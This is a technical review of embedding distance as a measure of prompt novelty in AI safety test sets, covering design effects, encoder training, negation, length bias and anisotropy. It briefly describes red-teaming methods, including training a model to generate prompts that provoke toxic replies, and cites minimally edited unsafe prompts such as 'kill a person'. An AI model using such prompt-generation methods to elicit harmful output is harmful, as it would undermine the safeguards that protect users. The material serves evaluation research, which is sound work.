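# Embedding distance as a measure of novelty in AI safety test sets

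## Embedding distance and its use in safety test sets

Embedding distance is an estimate of how different two texts are. A model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the embedding distance is the distance between the two vectors. Builders of AI safety test sets use it mainly to judge novelty, meaning whether a new test prompt adds something to the set or only rewords a prompt already in it.

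Many of these prompts come from red teaming, the search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully, so that its developers can fix the failure. Testers run a set of such inputs against a model and count how often it does something it should not. Other prompts come from datasets for guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that screen what enters or leaves an AI system. *UniGuard* (2026) warns that a guardrail model can err by letting harm through or by blocking a harmless request. Its developers need labelled examples for training and testing. WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, the two datasets behind the guard models in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), contain conversations labelled by people and language models. The training sets that *TRACE* (2026) lists range from 10,500 to 2.8 million samples. Nobody can check millions of samples for repeats by eye, which is much of the reason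 an automatic measure is appealing.

### Why repeats make a result look stronger

Suppose a model answers 300 red-team prompts safely. If the prompts are independent draws from the population the tester cares about, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, by a standard rule of thumb. If the prompts are instead 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the tester has made only 30 observations. The reported score is still perfect, but the upper bound is 3/30, or 10%.

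Most real sets fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle them with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) brings to the evaluation of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of items in a group of related items, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten wordings per request and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 300 prompts are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5.5%.

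The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recomputed the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on ordinary capability tests. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share one passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once the calculation allowed for the grouping. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

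Repeats also skew the average towards the repeated requests. Of the 210 safety benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% rely mainly or only on the proportion of items with a given yes-or-no outcome. A request that appears ten times is counted ten times in that proportion.

Some people who work with red-team sets complain that the entries are repetitive. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. One said that most entries in BeaverTails, a widely used set of 30,207 question-answer pairs, reconstruct the same harmful action. Another found that many of the 500 prompts in AdvBench differ only superficially. These are two people's impressions, not counts, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of a trivia test, reports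 that the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

### From text to distance

Write φ(x) for the vector that an encoder φ assigns to a text x. This vector is the text's sentence embedding. The six encoders that Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compares produce 384 or 768 numbers per text. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

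cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator cancels the effect of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, which is 0.04 in this example. A text's nearest neighbour in a collection is the member at the smallest distance from it.

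Distances like these carry information about meaning only because of how the encoder learned. Many encoders learn by contrast. The trainer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases, and feeds them to the encoder in batches. For each text its partner is the positive example and the other texts in the batch serve as negatives, the arrangement that *StaRSE* (2026) uses for a set of compact Russian encoders. The common training loss, InfoNCE, has this form for a single text q with partner k⁺, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives it:

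loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, kⱼ)/τ) ]

Here q and k stand for the texts' vectors, and the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives. The temperature τ is a small positive number that sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. The loss falls when the partner moves closer or a negative moves away, so training pulls paraphrases together and pushes unmatched texts apart.

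The trainer's choice of negatives affects how much the encoder learns. Suppose τ is 0.05, the partner's cosine is 0.8, and there is one negative. If the negative's cosine is 0.7, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 0.3, the loss is below 0.0001 and the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from the comparison. This explains the interest in "hard" negatives, texts that resemble q without matching it, which force an encoder to learn finer distinctions, according to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026).

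This loss has no term for harm, so two requests with different harmful aims end up far apart only if the training pairs happened to reward that separation.

### The novelty of one prompt and the diversity of a set

The basic novelty score of a new prompt x, given a reference set R of existing prompts, is the distance to its nearest neighbour there:

novelty(x) = min over r in R of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(r))]

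*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of creativity in AI agents that do machine-learning engineering, computes this nearest-neighbour score for each attempt against all earlier ones. It also tries the distance to the centroid (the average of the earlier vectors) and the average distance to all earlier attempts. These measures can give very different results. Suppose R holds 100 prompts, one identical to x and the other 99 at a distance of 0.8 from it. The nearest-neighbour score is 0, which is correct for an exact copy, but the average distance is about 0.79, which makes the copy look new.

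Novelty is always relative to R. Adding prompts to R can lower the score of x but never raise it, so scores measured against archives of different sizes are not comparable. The score also depends on a single neighbour, which is a drawback in spaces where a few points, called hubs, are neighbours of very many others.

Diversity is a property of a whole set. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides it into variety (how many categories the set contains), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Adding a novel item can lower a set's measured diversity. Suppose two prompts are 0.8 apart and a third is added at 0.4 from each. The third prompt is far from being a duplicate, but the average distance between pairs, a common diversity score, drops from 0.8 to 0.53.

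Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that a diverse test set can still be incomplete, since a handful of very dissimilar test cases may miss most of the prompts that would make the model fail. The literature does not always distinguish diversity from novelty. Under a heading about prompt novelty, *PersonaTeaming* (2026) measures the diversity of a set of edits. It subtracts the vector of each seed prompt from that of the successful prompt derived from it, then averages the distances between the resulting differences.

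### Four uses of distance

Hong and colleagues train one language model to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from another. With ordinary training of this kind, the first model settles on a few prompts that work and repeats them. Their method therefore also rewards it for embedding distance from earlier prompts, measured by cosine similarity, and for low word overlap with them. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses the same two measures.

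Distance can also serve as a sampling rule for where new data should go. *GRAID* (2025) sets target positions across the embedding space and generates guardrail training texts to match them.

The simplest use of embedding distance is to filter out near-duplicates. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) thins out a pool of safe and unsafe prompts by finding the closest pair, discarding the more redundant member, and repeating until the desired number remains. *SimpleQA Verified* instead uses a fixed cut-off. Its team treated questions with a cosine similarity of 0.77 or more to another question as candidates for removal, and this step reduced the set from 3,095 questions to 2,871.

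Finally, embedding distance can help show which kinds of harm a test set covers. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) embeds the prompts of several benchmarks, groups them into clusters, labels six clusters with harm categories, and compares how much of each benchmark falls into each category.

A poor distance measure causes different problems in each use. A prompt writer trained to increase the distance will learn any easy trick that raises it. A filter that wrongly treats a new prompt as a duplicate deletes it, so the test set misses any failure the prompt would have exposed. On a map of the prompts, a dense region can hide the absence of a particular harm, and a gap can lead people to write unnecessary prompts.

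### A worked example

Imagine a household assistant with three rules. It must not help anyone spoil a surprise, pry into private things, or forge a message. The reference set so far contains one prompt:

- **A:** "How can I find out where my sister hid my birthday present?"

Three candidates arrive. The distances are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched.

| Candidate | Distance from A | Wording | Topic | Harm |
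|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B:** "My sister has put my birthday gift away somewhere. What's the best way to track it down?" | 0.15 | new | same | same (spoiling a surprise) |
| **C:** "How can I find out where my sister hid her diary?" | 0.12 | almost the same | close | new (prying) |
| **D:** "Write a note in my teacher's name that cancels Friday's homework." | 0.80 | new | new | new (forgery) |

A filter that drops everything within 0.2 of A keeps D and removes both B and C. If the aim is to cover all three rules, the test set doesn't need B, but removing C leaves one rule untested. Lowering the cut-off to 0.13 makes the result worse, since the filter then keeps B and still removes C. No cut-off can keep C and drop B, because C is closer to A than B is.

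The table separates three kinds of novelty. Novelty of wording is a new way to phrase a request. Novelty of topic is new subject matter, which can appear without any new harm. For example, a question about how to get an uncle to reveal the guest list of a surprise party is no longer about presents, but it still breaks the first rule. Novelty of harm is a difference in the harm sought, its target or the means used.

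The table omits a fourth kind of novelty, that of the target model's behaviour, because it can't be determined from the prompts without running the model. Behaviour is novel when the model responds to a prompt differently from how it responded to the reference prompts. For example, it might refuse A but answer B. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 115 groups of prompts to study such shifts. Each group holds a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Models often switched between safe and unsafe replies when only the paraphrase changed. B may therefore expose a new failure even though it covers no new harm.

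Conversely, two test items with little text in common can still rank models alike. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes overlap in the text of test items from overlap in how they rank models. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure because someone has to judge the replies, and *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) notes that the choice of judge model or even the style of a reply can substantially alter the reported outcome. More prompts like B would help a tester check robustness to rephrasing, while C and D would help an auditor check whether the set covers every harm.

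### What it would take to trust the distance

Distance can stand in for novelty of harm only if it orders items correctly, placing C farther from A than B is. Encoders do fairly well at judging general similarity of meaning. Tacheny checked six of them against human similarity ratings for 1,379 sentence pairs and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Any two encoders still put between 8% and 15% of the comparisons in opposite order. Because the raters judged how similar everyday sentences were in meaning, the result is encouraging for B but provides little evidence about C.

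A threshold would also have to work across encoders, and raw cosine thresholds do not. In Tacheny's test, a cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% of the same pairs with another, while people rated 24.5% of them that similar. This is partly because of anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions, which gives even unrelated texts a high cosine. Tacheny corrects for this by fitting a rising curve from cosine to human rating for each encoder. With a cut-off of 0.8, calibration raised the share of accepted pairs that people had also rated that similar from between 29% and 73%, depending on the encoder, to between 79% and 86%. But the calibrated scale measures only the kind of similarity that people rated. A scale for novelty of harm would need pairs that people had rated for sameness of harm, and it would still leave C closer to A than B,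 because a rising curve never changes the order of pairs.

The distance should also ignore features unrelated to harm, such as length or sentence form, but this is hard with safety data. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guardrail project for Southeast Asian languages, cites earlier findings that synthetic safety sets often phrase safe examples as questions and harmful ones as commands. An encoder that distinguishes questions from commands would then separate the two classes by sentence form rather than by harm. In response, the project deleted examples that a simple word-count classifier could label with confidence, which cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 samples per language.

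*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests this point directly by scoring model replies on their cosine similarity to the average of known safe replies. On two human-labelled datasets, with the topic held fixed and four encoders, the probability that a safe reply outscored an unsafe one was between 0.46 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Reply length alone did about as well on one dataset (0.53) and better on the other (0.60). Scoring the same vectors along the line from the average unsafe reply to the average safe one raised the probability to between 0.59 and 0.74, so the vectors did contain information about safety that closeness to known examples failed to capture. The result applies to novelty scores only by analogy, because Kadadekar used replies and an average rather than prompts and nearest neighbours. But a novelty score has the same limitation,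 since it measures how far a prompt is from the known prompts and not whether the difference lies in the harm.

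## What sentence encoders register: topic, wording, length and intent

An encoder learns which texts to place close together from the pairs its trainers chose. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to bring paraphrases together, which may not place a question near its correct long answer because the two are worded so differently. An encoder trained to recognise writing style would arrange the same texts differently. A safety team that uses an encoder trained by others therefore also adopts their decision about what counts as similar.

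### What the training pairs reward

*Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual training data for sentence encoders and finds that little of it concerns what a speaker is trying to do. Search data such as MS MARCO pair a query with a relevant passage, which rewards shared topics and often shared words. Inference data pair a sentence with one that follows from it, such as "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" with "The boy does a skateboarding trick". Training without labels typically alters a text slightly and pairs the result with the original, so the encoder learns to place near-identical texts together.

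Another source is sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the rating scale, here rescaled to run from 0 to 1: 0 for texts on different topics, 0.2 for texts that share only a topic, 0.4 for texts that also share some details, and 1 for texts that are fully equivalent. In the household example, the question about the hidden present (A) and the one about the hidden diary (C) would probably score about 0.4, while A and the forged note (D) would score 0. C and D each break a rule that A does not, but the scale-based scores reflect only the change of topic, not the change in harm.

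Contrastive training adds to the problem, because most negatives in a batch are on other topics and topic alone is usually enough to pick out the right partner. Hard negatives that differ only in purpose would help, but training on them makes retrieval generalize less well. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) contrasts ordinary search, where a relevant topic is enough, with tasks that must reject near-identical wording with a different meaning or intent. Developers who mainly want a good search tool have little reason to accept weaker retrieval.

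### Negation and other small edits

Negation is a convenient test because one added word reverses a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. Cao used a program to negate the first sentence in each of a set of pairs that people had rated for similarity, then checked whether that sentence was closer to its negation or to its original partner. For pairs rated nearly unrelated, the negation was closer in 99% of cases, averaged over eight general-purpose encoders, which is reasonable because the negation at least shares the topic. But the negation was also closer in about 23% of cases for pairs rated 0.8 or higher. The two came out about even for pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, so reversing a sentence's meaning has roughly the same effect on cosine similarity as changing or omitting some of its details.

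In a harder test, SemAntoNeg, encoders must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that mix negations with antonyms. Random guessing would score 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%, and two older ones, including the popular all-mpnet-base-v2, scored 31% and 35%. One encoder built on a language model with 7 billion parameters reached 82%, but another of similar size scored only 59%. Cao then gave more weight to the vector entries that best separated paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, this raised the average from 59% to 74%. The vectors evidently contained information about negation that plain cosine similarity hardly used.

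Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compared the effect of inserting "not" with that of inserting an article such as "the". They scored the overlap between the two sets of similarities from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). On short Dutch skill descriptions, the overlap ranged from 0.02 to 0.98, depending on the encoder. This ranking of encoders calls for caution because the words were inserted at random positions and often made the text ungrammatical. One encoder, MPNet, gave some similarities near −1 after a single insertion, which suggests that something other than meaning affected the scores. A comparison within one encoder is more informative, and it shows that a one-word change of meaning is harder to detect in a longer text. For LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, the overlap on English web text was 0.36 for short sentences and 0.56 for the full collection,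 which includes longer ones.

These tests do not show whether encoders fail to register meaning or register it but respond more strongly to wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separated these two possibilities. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's texts, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. With these natural wordings, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons.

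Frias then wrote four variants of each original, two that kept its decision and two that reversed it. In each case, one variant was close to the original in wording and the other was distant. At the same level of word overlap, reversals moved the vector more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The probability that a paraphrase got a higher similarity score than a reversal was 0.79 to 0.90 for the two best encoders. It stayed near the 0.5 expected by chance for the encoder in a working agent system that Frias audited. All the encoders separated high from low word overlap almost perfectly. The set has only ten pairs per variant and task, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits Cao's. Good encoders register a reversed meaning, but in ordinary text the change in wording usually has the larger effect.

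### Implied meaning

Whether a text is harmful often depends on something it doesn't state. Sun and colleagues tested 14 encoders on seven datasets that require inferring unstated meaning, covering implication, presupposition, reference, political stance, implicit hate speech, social bias and political slant. Their baseline was a bag of tokens, which records the words and word pieces in a text but not their order.

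| Method | Average over seven datasets | Implicit hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 44.8% | 27.5% |
| Bag of tokens | 62.2% | 59.6% |
| Sentence-BERT, the weakest encoder on average | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| GTE-Qwen, the strongest on average | 75.2% | 65.6% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that encoders capture little implied meaning. This holds for the smaller encoders, which beat the baseline by 3 to 8 points, but the best one's 13-point gain is more than marginal. On implicit hate speech, the dataset closest to safety work, the best encoder gained only 7.5 points and one did no better than the baseline.

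*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that classifies BGE embeddings, concludes more favourably that the embeddings capture a prompt's main intent. More than 93% of the prompts its best models flagged as harmful were harmful. This is compatible with the negation results because a classifier can learn which directions matter for harm, much as Cao's reweighting did for negation, whereas a distance-based novelty score uses every direction without reweighting. The paper also reports that a benign framing, such as an educational scenario, moves a harmful prompt into the region between the two classes, so framing changes the distance even when the request stays the same.

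### Safe and unsafe prompts in nearly the same words

The most direct evidence on safety prompts comes from pairs that share wording but differ in harmfulness. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts made by minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, wrote the 50 missing counterparts and measured all 250 pairs with 11 encoders. Because encoders differ in the similarity they give to unrelated prompts, the team rescaled each cosine:

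normalised similarity = (cos − m) / (1 − m)

Here m is the average cosine similarity between randomly paired prompts. A score of 0 means a pair is only as similar as the average random pair, and 1 means its two vectors point in the same direction.

| What distinguishes the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Average normalised similarity |
|---|---|
| Figurative or literal language | 0.36 |
| Two senses of one word | 0.42 |
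| The target of the action | 0.49 |
| A safe context, such as a video game | 0.59 |
| Asking for a historical fact or for a biased opinion | 0.64 |

The encoders did best when the edit changed the meaning of a word, such as "kill" in "kill a process" and "kill a person". They did worse when the action stayed the same and only its context changed. For example, most encoders gave similar vectors for questions about how to steal a car in a video game and how to steal one in reality.

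Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 write five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts from the Do-Not-Answer dataset by changing a few words. They kept the version closest to the original, and the average normalised similarity between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across encoders. Keeping only the closest version raises these figures, but a nearest-neighbour filter also selects the closest match.

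A second experiment tested whether prompts with the same type of harm lie close together. For each Do-Not-Answer prompt, the team counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours shared its harm type, out of 12 types. Requests for private personal details clustered well, and disinformation clustered worst. The privacy prompts also tend to be similar in form (many are requests for a named person's email address or phone number), while the disinformation prompts range from rumours to spam. The clusters may therefore reflect a shared form of request as much as a shared harm. Two encoders that lead general benchmarks clustered the harm types less well than the small ST5-Base.

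No comparable measurement appears to exist for OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) shows that OR-Bench's hardest prompts lie near harmful ones in the internal states of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Those states are not sentence embeddings, so a sentence encoder might arrange the prompts differently.

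Even the XSTest comparison differs slightly from the one a novelty filter has to make. Each XSTest pair has one safe and one unsafe prompt, whereas A and C in the household example break two different rules. Kim and colleagues also had no matching set of unsafe prompts reworded with the same aim, so we cannot tell from their results whether a prompt that keeps the wording but changes the harm lies closer to the original than one that keeps the harm but changes the wording. The prompt groups that Uppaal and colleagues built would allow part of this comparison, but they removed near-duplicates by word overlap instead of embedding distance.

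### Text length

Length can change a similarity score even if the harm stays the same. In the largest test of this, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) rechecked an earlier finding by Liu about Reddit. Liu had reported that comments by conservative users in one forum became more alike after late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT, while comments by liberal users in another changed much less. Liu and Shu traced most of this result to comment length.

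They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words, cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, and computed the average cosine over all pairs at each length. Under DeBERTa, a language model not trained to judge sentence similarity, the average rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, a rise eight times the shift in the original finding. Under BGE, which was trained for similarity, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612. Under all-mpnet-base-v2 it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. If diversity is scored as the average distance between pairs, lengthening the excerpts from 10 to 150 words lowers the score of the same comments by two thirds under DeBERTa and by 29% under BGE.

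This happens because DeBERTa and BGE place long comments closer to the average direction of the whole collection, and therefore closer to one another. A comment's closeness to that direction correlated with the logarithm of its length at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

Liu and Shu ran a placebo test to find out how much of the Reddit result comment length could explain. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months, which removed links to topic, author, politics and date. The placebo still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two camps. Conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and the end of that decline had looked like a change in what people wrote. When Liu and Shu compared comments only with others of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant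 under any of the three encoders. Builders of test sets could run the same test on their prompts, using embeddings they have already computed.

Centring, a common remedy for a shared direction, subtracts the collection's average vector from each text's vector. It did not remove the length effect. After centring, the average DeBERTa similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Centring and then rescaling each vector to length 1 can even reverse a real difference. Liu and Shu showed this with short stories from an earlier experiment, in which writers who had seen an AI-generated idea produced more similar stories than writers who had not. After centring and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less similar under all three encoders. Their vectors were closer to the average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling magnified the small differences among them.

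The direction of length's effect on similarity also depends on the texts. On answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, similarity under BGE barely changed with length, while similarity under all-mpnet-base-v2 fell with length up to about 40 words. Choosing an encoder that is less sensitive to length has its own drawback, since all-mpnet-base-v2, the steadiest of the three on Reddit, got 31% on Cao's harder negation test.

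Cutting a comment to ten words removes content as well as length. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, separated the two effects by lengthening sentences in different ways. On scientific abstracts embedded with BGE, repeating each sentence up to ten times slightly lowered the average distance between texts. Joining each sentence to nine random others lowered it about three times as much, so most of the effect in that test came from mixing in more content.

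Foland (2025) was more reassuring, concluding in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* that length alone was unlikely to change cosine similarity much. Foland had a language model write 490 paragraphs, mostly of 40 to 100 words, and eight paraphrases of each, some shorter and some longer. With the MiniLM encoder, a paraphrase stayed very similar to its source unless their lengths differed greatly. No single entry of the vectors had a correlation above 0.45 with relative length.

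Foland compared each paragraph with its own paraphrase, so shared meaning kept the similarity high. Liu and Shu compared mostly unrelated comments, where the common direction accounts for nearly all of the similarity. Foland also used a different encoder and mainly examined vector entries one at a time, although weak correlations in many entries can add up to a strong one.

Judging by Foland's own figures, MiniLM does seem to encode length to some extent. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas chance would produce about 0.015 with 4,410 texts, or 0.045 if only the 490 source paragraphs count as independent. The two results are compatible because length may matter little when filtering for close paraphrases, yet still distort the average distance across a whole set.

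### False novelty and hidden novelty

Embedding distance can overstate or understate a test prompt's novelty. A prompt that repeats a known harm in new words, at a different length or inside a new framing can look novel because it lies far from existing prompts. A new harm described in familiar words can be missed, because changing the target or purpose, or adding or removing "not", moves the vector only a little.

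A long prompt can produce both errors. Encoders commonly build a text's vector by averaging over its parts. Gao and colleagues show what this implies if a text's vector is simply the average of its k sentence vectors, each of length 1. The average distance from the text to its own sentences is then

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

where C is the average distance between the sentences. Imagine a prompt with nine sentences about a family holiday and one household request, with every sentence at a distance of 0.8 from every other. The formula and the same averaging rule give these distances:

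| Comparison | Distance | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A request alone and the same request with the holiday story | 0.47 | same |
| The same request with two different stories | 0.26 | same |
| Two different requests with the same story | 0.03 | may be new |

Without the story, the two different requests would be 0.8 apart. Real encoders average sentences less neatly than this, but when Gao and colleagues encoded ten-sentence texts with BGE, the distance from a text to its sentences rose with the variety of the sentences (rank correlation 0.88). Test sets that place many requests in one fixed template are therefore prone to hidden novelty, while repeating one request in many templates tends to produce false novelty.

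Filters in common use make the second kind of mistake. Frias tested the redundancy filter in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents, which by default removes any document whose cosine similarity to another is above 0.95. In 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the encoder, it removed a document that contradicted the one it kept. A reviewer can find reworded repeats by reading the finished set, but can't find the prompts that the filter removed. Checking for hidden novelty therefore requires keeping the rejected prompts and reading a sample of them.

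## Anisotropy: when unrelated texts already look similar

Anisotropy raises the similarity of unrelated texts more in some encoders than in others. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average similarity of random pairs under 19 encoders and found values from 0.016 for all-mpnet-base to 0.996 for GPT-2, an older language model. A high average shifts the scale on which people set duplicate thresholds. In some encoders, anisotropy also changes which texts are nearest neighbours, which is worse for a novelty score.

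### How a shared component shifts the scale

Suppose every text's vector has length 1 and contains the same component, which points in a direction s. The rest of each vector is individual to its text and perpendicular to s. If the shared part has squared length a, the individual part has squared length 1 − a, by Pythagoras. The vectors of two texts are then

u = √a s + √(1 − a) p

v = √a s + √(1 − a) q

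where s, p and q all have length 1. The cosine of two vectors of length 1 is their dot product. The cross terms vanish because s is perpendicular to p and q, which leaves

cos(u, v) = a + (1 − a) cos(p, q)

With a = 0.6, two unrelated texts, whose individual parts are perpendicular, score 0.6. A pair whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The cosine distance is

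1 − cos(u, v) = (1 − a)(1 − cos(p, q))

so the shared part multiplies every distance by the same factor, here 0.4. The ranking of pairs doesn't change, and every text keeps its nearest neighbour. But a fixed cut-off now means something else. A filter that drops everything within 0.2 of an existing prompt requires a cosine of 0.8 between the individual parts when a is 0, and only 0.5 when a is 0.6. The average distance over a whole set shrinks by the same factor, and the Vendi Score, another measure of a set's diversity, falls too.

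If the individual parts average to zero across many texts, the average cosine between random pairs equals a. The table uses Parupudi's averages as values of a to show how similar the individual parts must be for a pair to reach a cosine of 0.8.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Individual similarity needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.80 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.71 |
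| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.34 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | none (every pair exceeds 0.8) |

Differences like these help explain why the same threshold accepted almost five times as many pairs with one encoder as with another in Tacheny's test. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a benchmark that matches idioms across languages, used two encoders to score the same 18,785 pairs. A single threshold again accepted very different numbers of pairs, but the encoders' rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.784.

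A search engine can work despite a high baseline, because it needs only the top results. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026), which reports similarities of 0.4 to 0.7 between unrelated texts, makes this point. It also argues that if unrelated pairs score 0.75 and real links 0.95, no threshold can separate them across millions of texts. The derivation doesn't support this second claim. A constant shared part compresses both groups equally, so a threshold in the right place works as well as before. If no threshold works, the cause must be something else, such as a shared part that varies from text to text.

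Kim and colleagues used a normalised similarity for safety prompts, (cos − m)/(1 − m), which undoes the shift. It is the equation above solved for cos(p, q), with the average random similarity m as the estimate of a. Tacheny's calibration curves also correct for the shift, but they worked only partly on two datasets whose raters had different instructions. The encoders' results still agreed with one another, but the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings.

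The baseline also depends on the texts. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 between invoice texts under SBERT, an encoder trained for sentence similarity. Parupudi found averages of only 0.02 to 0.05 for four encoders of this type on mixed everyday sentences. Invoices resemble one another, so part of their baseline probably reflects shared content. Red-team prompts are also a narrow kind of text, so a builder needs two baselines, one from random pairs within the set and one from random pairs of ordinary text, to see how much of the similarity is specific to the prompts.

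### When the shared part varies

If the shared parts of two texts have different squared lengths, a and b, the cosine becomes

cos(u, v) = √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) cos(p, q)

and the ranking is no longer safe. Take a new prompt with a shared part of 0.6 and two reference prompts:

| Reference prompt | Shared part | Individual similarity to the new prompt | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.9 | 0 | 0.73 |
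| Related | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The unrelated prompt is the nearer neighbour, so the pairs are in the wrong order, and no new threshold or calibration curve can fix that. Length is one feature that can change the size of the shared part, as it did in the Reddit comments that Liu and Shu studied.

### Early findings

Researchers first noticed a shared component in static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the average vector was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector, which corresponds to an *a* of roughly 0.03 to 0.25. After they subtracted this average, much of what remained lay in about 8 of 300 directions. The two strongest directions partly reflected how common a word is.

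Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, language models that give a word a different vector in each context. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in most of the lower and middle layers and almost 1 in the last. Across the three models, only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, showed no anisotropy. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every score. For example, a similarity of 0.95 between two uses of a word looks high if random words average 0, but if they average 0.99, the two uses are less similar than random words are.

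These averages could not show whether the shared part was constant. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) tested this in *All Bark and No Bite* by splitting the cosine into one term per dimension (one entry of the vector) and averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or word pieces). A single dimension accounted for 76% of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer, 88% in BERT's second-to-last layer and more than 99% in two late layers of XLNet.

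Such a dimension would not harm rankings if its value were nearly the same for every token. Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions explained. The remaining dimensions explained 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer and 3% in XLNet's last layer, compared with 99.8% in Word2Vec, a static model. The dominant dimensions in BERT and XLNet therefore determined which tokens looked alike.

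In all the models, these dimensions responded strongly to full stops or to the first position in the input. Timkey and van Schijndel then standardised the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities closer to human ratings of word pairs in all but BERT's early layers. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still varied far more than the rest.

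### Nineteen encoders compared

The early work examined words in models not trained for similarity, whereas novelty filters usually compare whole texts with encoders that are. Parupudi compared both kinds of model on sentences, using 19 encoders with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten had contrastive training for similarity, and nine were plain language models. Parupudi scored sentence pairs with 19 similarity metrics and computed the Spearman (rank) correlation between the scores and the labels in seven datasets. Three of the datasets have graded similarity ratings, two mark paraphrases, and two record whether one sentence follows from another.

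A single large entry can affect some metrics more than others. Cosine multiplies matching entries, so one dimension with huge values can outweigh all the others. Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences, which gives large entries less weight than squaring the differences would. A rank-based metric replaces each entry with its rank within the vector, so a huge entry counts only as the largest.

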